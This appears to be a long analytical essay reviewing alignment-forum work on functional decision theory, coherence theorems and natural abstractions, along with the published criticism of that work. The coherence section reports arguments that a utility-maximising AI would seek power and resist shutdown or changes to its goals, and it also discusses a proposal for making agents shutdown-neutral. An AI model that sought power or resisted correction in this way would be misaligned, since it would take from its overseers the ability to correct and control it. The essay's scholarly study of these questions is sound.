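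The most thorough criticism on the forum itself came from William MacAskill, an academic moral philosopher who described himself as not much of a decision theorist. He wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), which he posted to LessWrong and called a sloppy note, because academic philosophers had said so little in public about FDT. He shared the referee's worries about impossible suppositions and about the meaning of "more utility", and collected passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to measure utility in several different ways.

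MacAskill's best-known example was Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right. You are alone in the universe and will never face another predictor. FDT recommends Left, because if your decision function output Left, there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thought this violated the basic principle that you should take the better option when you know exactly what each will bring.

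Abram Demski, who worked on decision theory at MIRI, had commented on a draft. He thought the objection was like blaming a gambler for losing a bet at excellent odds. Before the prediction is made, an agent who would take Left can expect to save $100 almost every time, with a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death. The policy is worth it unless such a death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill did not dispute this arithmetic, which is correct. He and Demski disagreed about whether those odds still matter to somebody looking at the bomb.

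MacAskill raised several problems that were not in the referee's published complaints. If Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, a predictor might rely on your nationality and never model your reasoning. FDT would then apparently recommend two-boxing, although one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was supposed to be its great success. Several readers accepted this conclusion and saw no problem with it, since your choice cannot change your nationality. MacAskill also doubted that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. Whether it does the same sum as ours depends on what the minus sign means there. If FDT needs a definite answer to such questions, its recommendations may depend on an arbitrary interpretation.

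Demski conceded a good deal in his comments under MacAskill's critique. He said the difficulty of defining these suppositions would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, though he thought none could. Logical induction partly answered the worry about coherence, but it had so far yielded only something closer to EDT. He agreed that the paper "dropped the ball" on fair problems, which it could have defined exactly for a simple class of games. He also withdrew an argument about physics and mathematics after another reader challenged it.

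Demski also corrected MacAskill, who had argued that an agent who judges choices by its earlier expectations would eat an avocado sandwich even after discovering that it prefers hummus. Demski replied that such an agent chooses among policies, and "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "eat avocado regardless". So forum discussion produced expert criticism, and concessions that matched some of the referee's main points, but nobody had to revise the paper as a result.

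### The companion paper

A related paper did pass peer review. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2020) presented FDT together with new counterexamples to CDT and EDT. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that it had been accepted by *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's most prestigious journals, which published it the next year.

The version on MIRI's website and an anonymised journal version both credit Spohn, Meacham, Gauthier and others with earlier, related ideas. The paper also acknowledges that FDT faces "new conceptual problems of its own". The referee had wanted both the credit and the acknowledgement from the other paper, which Soares also co-wrote. The two papers differ in too many ways to show that these changes led to acceptance, and acceptance does not mean that the reviewers believed the theory. But the paper does show that Soares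 could place the theory in the literature and that a leading journal would publish a case for FDT.

### Theories of rational choice and designs for agents

The argument resumed in June 2026, when a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog called FDT "not even wrong" and also argued that it was false. The post combined the referee's complaint about impossible suppositions with MacAskill's about algorithms, and concluded that FDT gives no definite answer in almost any case. A published academic decision theorist replied in early July, seven years after the referee's report became public. The reply, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, accepted that the theory might be underdefined and proposed a variant meant to avoid the problem.

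In the list of posts linking to MacAskill's critique, the attack had −13 points on LessWrong and the reply had 36. These scores somewhat support the charge that the readership is sympathetic, though readers may have disliked the attack's tone or its mistakes, and many argued with it in detail.

That month, another LessWrong writer proposed that people stop treating FDT as a decision theory and call it "commitment theory" instead. Nearly everyone agrees that if you could bind yourself in advance to refuse blackmail, you should. The writer proposes making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. People who keep it will act almost exactly like FDT agents. In Bomb they will take Left and die, but they need not claim that this is the rational choice at that moment. The post had 61 points and, unlike the 2017 paper, included long notes on Gauthier,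 Fisher, Meacham and others.

Schwarz had already said something similar. He was willing to accept that ideally rational agents would bind themselves to one-box if they knew about the problem before the prediction. When they later took one box, he thought, they would be carrying out a plan rather than making a decision. But he used Newcomb's Revenge to argue against binding oneself in advance to one-box in every such problem, since nobody knows which demon they will meet.

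MacAskill drew the same distinction in the language of ethics. A *criterion of rightness* determines which acts are right, while a *decision procedure* is a method that an agent follows. MacAskill thought CDT and EDT were criteria, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seemed to be looking for the best procedure. A causal theorist can consistently say that defecting against your twin is the rational act and that it is better to be a person who cooperates. Chappell had made much the same point with a story adapted from Derek Parfit. Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, so his violent neighbour leaves him alone. One day the neighbour threatens him by mistake, Joe ignores the threat, and the neighbour blows them both up. Chappell argued that taking the pill was sensible but ignoring that last threat was not.

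Demski rejected the separation between judging procedures and judging acts, because he thought the best procedures should recommend the best acts. Other defenders said they wanted to know what to build into an AI, and that philosophers were asking a different question. The two sides agree about what each policy would earn but disagree about which question those earnings help to answer. This is why Bomb and the blackmail case never settle anything, and no amount of reading would resolve the disagreement.

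It doesn't excuse the paper, though. Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT as a "normative theory of decision-making" and compared it directly with CDT and EDT, so a philosopher could reasonably judge it as a rival to them. Schwarz, the referee, had also considered the engineer's question. For a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cared about other people, since it would cooperate with its twin without needing a new theory. The missing account of impossible suppositions is a problem of rigor whichever question FDT is meant to answer. An engineer would have to supply that account before the agent could make any choice, even though a philosopher can discuss the theory without it.

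## The claim that coherence theorems show advanced agents maximise utility

The paper on functional decision theory claimed too much for one theorem about rational preferences. Forum writers built a more influential argument on a family of such theorems. They argued that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values. They concluded that a sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility, because it won't throw away things it values.

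### The argument from wasted resources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro seems to have started this line of argument in a 2007 paper. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings the next year, he wrote that, by a theorem of economics, a utility function can represent any system's preferences unless the system has "vulnerabilities" that waste its resources.

Yudkowsky gave the best-known forum version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which he wrote in 2017 for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and later posted to LessWrong. His opening example is a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Starting with a mushroom slice, they pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They end up with the same slice and one penny less. A series of trades like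 this is a *money pump*. The person has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in at least one way they care about and no worse in any other.

Yudkowsky's claim covered much more than circular preferences. He wrote that failing to look like an expected utility maximiser "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies", and that only expected utility had a "great big family of discovered theorems" supporting it. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* described these theorems in much the same way.

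This claim was a premise in arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous. According to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), authors who made the claim typically went on to suggest that a utility-maximising AI would seek power and resources and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. Yudkowsky also cited the theorems against people who hoped to avoid these dangers by building a capable agent that did not use expected utility.

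### Four axioms

The best known of the theorems is the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
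- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when it would otherwise get the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when X is likely enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when Z is likely enough.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*) such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …, where each *p* is the probability of that outcome. In the usual proof, the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent likes exactly as much, and the outcome's utility is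 the probability of getting the best outcome in that gamble. Without completeness there may be no such gamble, because the agent may be unable to rank the outcome against a range of gambles.

The theorem itself doesn't involve trades or losses. Connecting it to exploitation requires a separate argument that an agent which breaks an axiom is open to a money pump. Yudkowsky gave one for independence, using a famous experiment. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a coin flip added to decide whether you get to choose at all, so independence requires the same preference in both cases. Someone with the usual preferences would pay a penny before the flip to switch to the $5 million gamble and, after winning the flip, another penny to switch back.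 A person who foresaw the second offer could avoid the loss by refusing the first. The essay has no comparable argument for completeness.

### An agent that cannot rank its options

Thornley examined the theorems that writers had cited and found that none shows what the argument needs. Leonard Savage's theorem and Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and none of the three involves exploitation. Cox's theorem and the "Dutch book" arguments, which show that a bettor with inconsistent probabilities can be led into a guaranteed loss, only constrain beliefs.

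The remaining theorem, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, does concern dominated strategies. Yudkowsky had named it as the real argument, while admitting that he could not reduce it to a simple demonstration. The theorem shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the proof represents a policy as a list of numbers, one for how well it does in each circumstance. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no such numbers, so the theorem assumes completeness.

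Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when offered two options, because there are two ways to lack a preference. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either will make you prefer that pot. But if you cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not help. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and it makes your preferences incomplete even if you pick one arbitrarily.

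In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a simple money pump that seems to exploit such gaps. Suppose an agent has A, prefers it to A-minus, which is A less a dollar, and cannot rank B against either. Its preferences allow it to swap A for B, and then B for A-minus. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

Thornley's defence is a rule that the agent should never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, the agent has turned down A, so it must refuse A-minus and keep B. It does not consider B worse than A, so it has lost nothing by its own standards. It still has no preference between B and A-minus, and refuses A-minus only because it remembers turning down A.

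Thornley showed that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can work out what it would do later. Suppose the agent gives up A for a later choice between B and C. The rule would cause trouble only if it forbade B for being worse than A and left the agent with C, which it likes even less. But then both B and C would be worse than A, and an agent that could see this would have kept A.

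A commenter found a mistake in the rule. Suppose you turn down X for a better gamble and have bad luck. Someone then offers you a slightly worse version of X, which still beats what the gamble gave you. Under the rule, you must refuse it. Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has not since learned anything about an uncertain outcome.

### What the posts had claimed

Some readers objected that *There are no coherence theorems* attacked a claim nobody had made. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the title plainly wrong, because the cited theorems exist and are about a kind of coherence. In the comments, he also argued that one could deny the existence of voting impossibility theorems in the same way, by pointing out that their assumptions sometimes fail. He was confident that almost none of the quoted authors thought every advanced AI must maximise expected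 utility. For example, an AI might break an axiom in a trivial case that never came up.

Habryka had a point about the title, which depends on a narrow definition of "coherence theorem". But the claim Thornley denied was weaker than Habryka supposed. It was that every agent which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. Yudkowsky's "always" commits him to that claim, and no theorem on the list proves it.

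Yudkowsky's essay did contain caveats. In the conclusion, he offers expected utility as an "interim answer" about how an advanced AI might look to us, at least approximately. In a footnote, he concedes that his demonstrations are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". By the new alignment journal's standard for caveats, that concession belonged in the main text. It also covers only his own demonstrations, while the error was in his account of the professional theorems behind them.

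Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. He would exploit circular preferences in the usual way. Whenever an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and he did not expect it to object. He would then add the complete class theorem to get the result. Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would object. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which cannot be exploited because it wants nothing. He added that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money. Other readers asked how this applied to Thornley's agent, which does want things, and Yudkowsky did not identify a loss in his comments.

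Thornley's argument was weaker on transitivity. A commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. If it picks C, it will pay a penny to move up to B and another to reach A, which it could have had for nothing. An agent that foresaw these trades would choose A at the start, but it would also pay a penny to avoid being offered them. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though not dominated. He also said he had become less convinced that advanced AI would foresee its trades. Without that assumption, the money pump seemed to work.

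### Whether the rule produces a maximiser anyway

Another reply is that we can accept Thornley's rule but it doesn't matter, because decision theory describes what an agent does, and an agent that always sticks to its earlier choices behaves as if it had complete preferences.

Thornley conceded part of this. Once the agent has picked A over B, it must act as if it prefers A to a slightly worse B. It can still have no preference between A and B, or between A and a slightly better B. After enough varied choices, it would have to behave as if its preferences were complete, but that might take a very long time or never happen.

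A better answer is that whether the claim holds depends on what the agent's preferences are about. Thornley's example was an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. This agent is wasting money if it cares only about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that ranks the agent's actual history above every other. If histories count as outcomes, Thornley's agent is therefore a maximiser, but only in a sense that applies to every agent, and nothing follows about power or shutdown. The claim is informative if only ordinary outcomes count, but then Thornley's agent is a counterexample.

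### Contracts between subagents

Thornley had also entered an alignment contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences for safety, which he developed in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). An agent with a preferential gap between being shut down and staying on has no reason to give anything up to influence which happens. If the agent were merely indifferent, a slight improvement to either option would give it a reason to interfere.

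The entry prompted the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell to write *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which argues that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and will swap it only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they cannot rank anchovy against either of the others. John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

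John and David can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. With some probability, John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and with another probability, David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If they choose the probabilities so that they are as likely as before to end up with anchovy, the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Whenever both men give up their vetoes, the contract also ranks the toppings in a fixed order. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

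This works against an agent that accepts a swap only when it strictly prefers the new option. Thornley had already noted in his post that such an agent can miss gains. If it is offered B for A and then an improved A for B, it refuses the first swap and never gets the improved A. His own rule takes account of the options an agent has rejected, so it does not clearly prevent this either. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged other gaps in their argument. The friends in their example ignore the future when trading but plan for it when signing the contract, and both must expect the same offers.

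Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written in 2023 with comments from Thornley and Wentworth, replied with formal proofs. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, rejects any that another available plan would beat, and chooses freely among the rest. It never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the world. This result is the strongest reply to Yudkowsky's remark about free money, and it rules out a general theorem that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies.

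Petersen also considered whether such an agent would gradually come to act like a maximiser. He compared it to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way. He proved that some gaps in preference always remain for agents that meet options they had not foreseen. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the agent had "frontloaded" the problem by settling everything when it picked a plan. That may be a serious difficulty for the shutdown proposal, which depends on the gaps affecting what the agent does, but it does not support the claim about exploitation.

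### A theorem that does hold

Wentworth and Lorell then proved a narrower result in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). It concerns an agent that moves between states in a deterministic world where only the final state has value. The agent's policy specifies its move from each state at each time. The theorem shows that some policies are optimal only if every final state is equally valuable. The simplest example is an agent that can reach every state at every step but always stays where it is. Staying in a state is optimal only if no other state is more valuable, and the agent would stay in any of them, so they must all be equally valuable.

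The proof is correct and needs no money pumps. It gives a reasonable answer to the complaint that any behaviour maximises something, because it allows the agent to value only a distant result. But it falls far short of the original claim. It leaves out uncertainty, so it cannot show that an agent maximises *expected* utility. Wentworth and Lorell called this omission the most important way in which the theorem is a toy.

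The theorem also excludes Thornley's agent, whose choices depend on what it turned down earlier, because the theorem assumes an agent with no memory apart from the current state. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gave the example of an agent that goes to prize room A if it entered the building by the front door and to prize room B if it entered by the side. This is inconsistent if only the rooms matter. If the final state records which door the agent used, each choice can be best, and the theorem no longer rules anything out. Wentworth replied that the theorem still rules out some behaviour when the agent's goals concern only a few moments separated by long stretches. That is fair, but someone has to show that advanced AI will have goals like that.

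### Academic versions

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave the most careful defence of completeness in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends each of the four axioms. He assumed that what is rational now cannot depend on options that are no longer available. Under that assumption, an agent holding B may take A-minus, whatever it once turned down. He used this to build a money pump in which the agent's preferences force it to lose. Thornley's rule violates this assumption. Gustafsson's argument concerns what rationality requires, about which philosophers can reasonably disagree. Predicting how AI will behave also requires assuming that advanced systems will ignore their own past choices, and a system with a memory has an obvious reason not to.

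Adam Bales, a philosopher who commented on a draft of Thornley's post, examined the whole inference in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which *Philosophical Studies* published online in 2023 and in a 2025 issue. He concluded that the inference fails, though partly for different reasons from Thornley's. He thought the clearest gap was continuity, because an agent that violates that axiom does not face a guaranteed loss. At worst, it will pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. He suspected that the money pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, so specialists still dispute Thornley's central point.

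Bales also doubted that advanced AI would avoid every possible money pump. Guarding against trades that nobody will offer has little benefit, and it uses computation that the AI could put towards something else. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences, yet companies survive in highly competitive markets. He thought competition might bring AI systems closer to maximising expected utility without making them do so fully.

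Later papers took up the criticism to varying degrees. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says coherence arguments are weaker than alignment writers had often assumed, and cites Petersen's proof. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which looks for utility functions in language models, calls preferences "coherent" if they are complete and transitive, on the grounds that such preferences do not contradict each other. But the person with the egg and the album does not contradict themselves either. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the data used to align AI systems generally have a related fault, because the people who supply them must always pick one answer and cannot say that two are incomparable.

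### How long the error lasted

Thornley's post of February 2023 came about fifteen years after Omohundro's 2007 paper and almost six years after Yudkowsky's essay. Thornley pointed out that one only had to look up what the theorems say to find the error. Robert Aumann had already published a utility theory without completeness in 1962, and one of Thornley's commenters cited it.

Earlier criticism from forum readers mostly addressed a different step of the argument. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour, because any behaviour can be coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a weaker version of the argument against him. Both described the coherence arguments much as Yudkowsky had.

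One insider, Wentworth, noticed the gap in 2019, two years after Yudkowsky's essay and nearly four before Thornley's post. Wentworth's post *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that will not trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. It points out that the agent is not necessarily exploitable, even though no utility function over toppings describes it. Wentworth publicly retracted this in 2023 because Soares had argued, in a discussion more than a year earlier, that such an agent would gain from a contract.

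Thornley was only partly an outsider. He trained in academic philosophy, and his profile as EJT lists a research post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and earlier work mainly on the moral importance of future generations. But he wrote the post during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and someone else helped him put it on the Alignment Forum. The field had paid a specialist to look at its arguments. No journal or conference had asked him to review the claim, and publishing *The Basic AI Drives* in conference proceedings had not exposed the error either.

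## Natural abstractions and earlier results in statistics

John Wentworth, who had noticed the gap in the coherence argument in 2019, was also developing a theory of how minds form concepts. Much of its mathematics closely resembles earlier results in statistics and information theory. Three readers later documented the similarities in detail, so it is possible to check how many of those results Wentworth had already credited.

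### The hypothesis

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different learning systems arrive at the same high-level summaries of the world. Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". A spinning gear has a vast number of atoms, but someone a few feet away only needs to know how fast it turns. If few details matter at a distance, then people, animals and AI systems should keep track of much the same ones and form similar concepts.

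This matters for alignment because an AI that shared our concepts would be easier to understand and instruct. If human values were a natural abstraction, even simple alignment methods might work.

Wentworth developed the idea from 2020 onwards in a long series of LessWrong posts, each adding a small piece. In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a review of the whole series on the same site, after checking their understanding with him and showing him a draft. They separated the claim that learning systems converge from the several versions of Wentworth's mathematical account of what they converge on.

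### Information that survives at a distance

The *entropy* of a variable X, written H(X), is your uncertainty about it in bits. The *mutual information* of X and Y is how much learning one reduces your uncertainty about the other, on average. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once you know Y. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. An exact record of the toss shares one bit of mutual information with it, and a record that is wrong 10% of the time shares about 0.53 bits.

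A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of data that is as useful as the full data for a particular purpose. A summary f(Y) of data Y is sufficient for predicting X if P(X|Y) = P(X|f(Y)). For example, the number of heads in 100 tosses is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias, so you don't need their order. A *minimal* sufficient statistic contains only the information needed for that purpose.

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth compared the physical world to the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each message in the sequence M₀, M₁, M₂, … depends only on the one before. By the data processing inequality, a standard result that he cites by name, the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ never rises as n grows. It also cannot fall below zero, so it levels off, after which each step loses almost none of it. Wentworth concluded that over a long enough distance, information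 either passes almost perfectly from layer to layer or disappears.

Perfect transmission requires a *deterministic constraint*, a quantity with the same value in neighbouring layers. In a sealed box of gas, where each layer is the state of the molecules at one moment, collisions soon scramble the molecules' positions, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same. Physicists use these quantities to describe a gas.

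In the general proof, the probability distribution P(M₀|Mₙ) carries everything the nth message tells you about the first. As the reviewers pointed out, this is a minimal sufficient statistic. Wentworth's proof appeals at this step to a "Minimal Map Theorem", which is a minor case of renaming, since a statistician would be unlikely to search for that term. One reader called the mathematics "pretty tautological", though interesting. It amounts to saying that you can replace a message with what it tells you about the original, and that you cannot keep losing information forever.

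The more serious problem was that Wentworth overstated the theorem when he cited it as showing that distant parts of a large system interact only through "some relatively low-dimensional summary". The reviewers noted in their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), that the theorem does not limit the size of the summary. If every player repeats the whole message perfectly, the theorem still holds and the "summary" is the whole message.

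### Information that survives resampling

The summary in the telephone theorem depends on how you divide the world into layers. Wentworth removed this dependence in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), starting from the idea that a good abstraction is available in many places. For example, you can estimate the gear's speed from any small patch of its metal.

Repeated resampling can find information that is stored in more than one place in a set of variables whose joint distribution is known. Each step discards the value of one randomly chosen variable and draws a new value from that variable's distribution given all the others. Anything that can still be worked out about the starting values after many steps must have been stored in more than one place.

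This is essentially *Gibbs sampling*, a standard way of drawing samples from a complicated distribution. The reviewers found only one slight difference, that the usual version goes through the variables in order. Gibbs sampling is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, and Wentworth had said so himself under the heading "… So We're Running MCMC?". He advised readers who had used such methods to rely on their experience. He was reusing the method for a new purpose, to learn which information about the starting point fades slowly, whereas statisticians want the starting point's influence to fade quickly.

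Suppose several slips of paper record the same toss of a fair coin, and you repeatedly erase one slip and draw a new value for it based on the others. If the records are exact and all say heads, you will always write heads again, so that one bit is kept forever. Now suppose each slip independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three slips that all say heads, you will write tails on the erased slip about 1% of the time. If you then erase one of the two remaining heads, one head and one tail are left, so the new value is equally likely to be heads or tails. Eventually all the slips will say tails, after about 300 replacements on average with three slips and nearly 9,000 with five.

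Adding slips delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. Every combination of heads and tails has nonzero probability, so the process can get from any combination to any other. A standard convergence theorem then implies that the distribution of the slips approaches the original joint distribution whatever their starting values, so their mutual information with those values falls to zero.

Wentworth knew this, and gave a similar example of a coin and a record with a 10% error rate. His solution was to consider infinitely many variables, but then the answer depends on whether the number of variables or the number of resampling rounds grows faster. For example, if *n* measurements of a stick each have an error of about σ, their average drifts by about σ/√*n* per round of resampling, or σ√(*t*/*n*) after *t* rounds. Information about the stick's length survives if *n* is much larger than *t*, and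 disappears if *t* is much larger than *n*. Wentworth used this example to illustrate the problem, but wrote that he would mostly ignore such subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later".

A year later, the reviewers observed that no mathematician had. They also objected to relying on infinite limits at all. The gear's speed matters a few feet away, but noise has erased any trace of it in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at infinite distance leaves that speed out. Likewise, five slips of paper preserve the result of the toss for thousands of steps, which is enough for most purposes, but the result still counts as lost under the limiting definition.

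### A theorem from the 1930s

Wentworth credited the earlier result in the name of the third piece of mathematics, the "generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem". The original theorem is about independent samples from one distribution. If you sample a normal distribution, the mean and variance of your sample contain all the information the sample has about the distribution. Together they are a *sufficient statistic*, and its size stays fixed however many data points you have. The theorem is that, under certain conditions, only *exponential families* have a sufficient statistic of fixed size. In these, the probability of *x* has the form *h*(*x*) exp(*u*(θ)·*g*(*x*)) / *Z*(θ), where θ stands for the unknown parameters and *Z*(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

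Wentworth extended this to networks in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a small sufficient statistic exists for the whole network, all but a few of the variables must follow the exponential form. The reviewers turned his sketch into a formal proof, apart from some technical conditions, and found that it covered more kinds of network than he had mentioned.

Statisticians had extended the theorem before, but in other directions. *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem* (Jeffreys, 1960) allowed the parameter or the observations to take only discrete values. Wentworth did leave out the known condition that the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter. A reader supplied it in the comments. For example, if samples are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown maximum, the largest sample is a sufficient statistic, but the distributions do not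 form an exponential family.

He had hoped to apply his version to the information that survives resampling, which would have made natural abstractions much easier to compute. In 2022 he mentioned a proof, but by the time of the review he had told the reviewers that it was wrong and that he thought the claim itself had an 80% chance of being false.

### What the review found

The reviewers complained of "little engagement with existing work" and listed other relatives of the theory. One was the *information bottleneck*, a machine learning method that compresses data X into a summary T while keeping information about a target Y. It minimises I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where β sets the weight given to keeping information about Y. Another was *partial information decomposition*, which separates the information that two variables both provide about a third from the information that only one provides and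 the information they provide only in combination. Wentworth had considered this one and told the reviewers that it dealt with systems too small for his purposes. A physicist added in the comments that researchers on quantum Darwinism also look for facts that many separate systems record.

These ideas are related but have different aims. The reviewers argued that explaining the connections would have let Wentworth use other people's evidence and helped specialists follow his work. They did not claim that any of these ideas contained his theorems.

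The reviewers had a stronger case that Wentworth overstated his results. He had written that one part of the hypothesis was "now basically proven": that a summary can represent the information relevant far away with far fewer dimensions than the system has. In the next sentence he acknowledged that he had not yet addressed the "dimension" of the summary. The reviewers replied that this was the part that needed proof. Most of his arguments about resampling were also only sketches.

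Two further objections concerned the definitions. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. If you encrypt a message with a function that nobody can practically invert, the result shares all its information with the original, but you can't use it to read the original. Two minds could therefore hold the "same" abstraction without being able to translate between their versions. The definitions also depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Their positions share information, but that shared information can vanish if you describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Wentworth answered that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. The reviewers were not convinced, because physicists routinely use centres of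 mass.

The reviewers also worried about the lack of experiments. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as largely empirical and had developed the theory to test it, but almost two years after he announced the project, there had been no major tests. He had run a few smaller ones but had not written them up. An attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, "basically did not work", but a test on an image-generating network had gone well. The reviewers suggested looking for the smallest adequate summary of images of handwritten digits and checking whether it recorded which digit each image showed.

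Nate Soares of MIRI posted a rougher review later that month. He admired Wentworth's ambition but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely.

### Defensible work and true work

In the comments, Wentworth "totally" agreed with the criticisms about infinite limits and about how minds encode their abstractions, and said both had been his main concerns in recent months. He also conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited" when he wrote that the claim was basically proven.

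He defended his informality, however. He thought researchers should formalise an idea only once they have found the right way to do so, because a rigorous proof about the wrong definitions is wasted effort. He argued that academic incentives push people to make their work much more defensible than is best for finding the truth. He wanted to get the right pieces quickly and leave defensible proofs for later. Until then, he saw little value in helping people find mistakes in places where he already doubted the formalism.

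One of the reviewers acknowledged that they had included some things in their own academic papers only to make the papers easier to defend. But they thought more precision would have helped Wentworth reach useful, true results sooner, and that he could be precise without working on the wrong question. They also hadn't realised that he considered the formalism provisional, because most of his writing suggested that much of the theory was finished. Wentworth conceded that the reviewer's instincts might be better than his here, since the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

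His defence is a reasonable justification for leaving a sketch rough, but not for calling the result basically proven, because readers cannot discount a provisional argument unless the author tells them it is provisional.

A reviewer later stood by the review's criticisms but was unsure how much good it had done. It had aimed to correct some junior researchers' rosy picture of the theory's progress, and interest then declined anyway. The reviewer also somewhat regretted that the review had not focused more on its authors' overall impression of the work and their main disagreements with Wentworth. The two sides had hardly seemed to disagree in the comments, yet the reviewer still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than their own view. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of an overview of alignment research, estimates the equivalent of one to ten people working on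 the topic full time.

### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell is more formal and handles finite sets of variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

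Her latent must meet two conditions. *Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know the latent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common. *Redundancy* means that either observation alone determines the latent. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both, because you can measure it in either of two distant regions, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one region doesn't help you predict those in the other.

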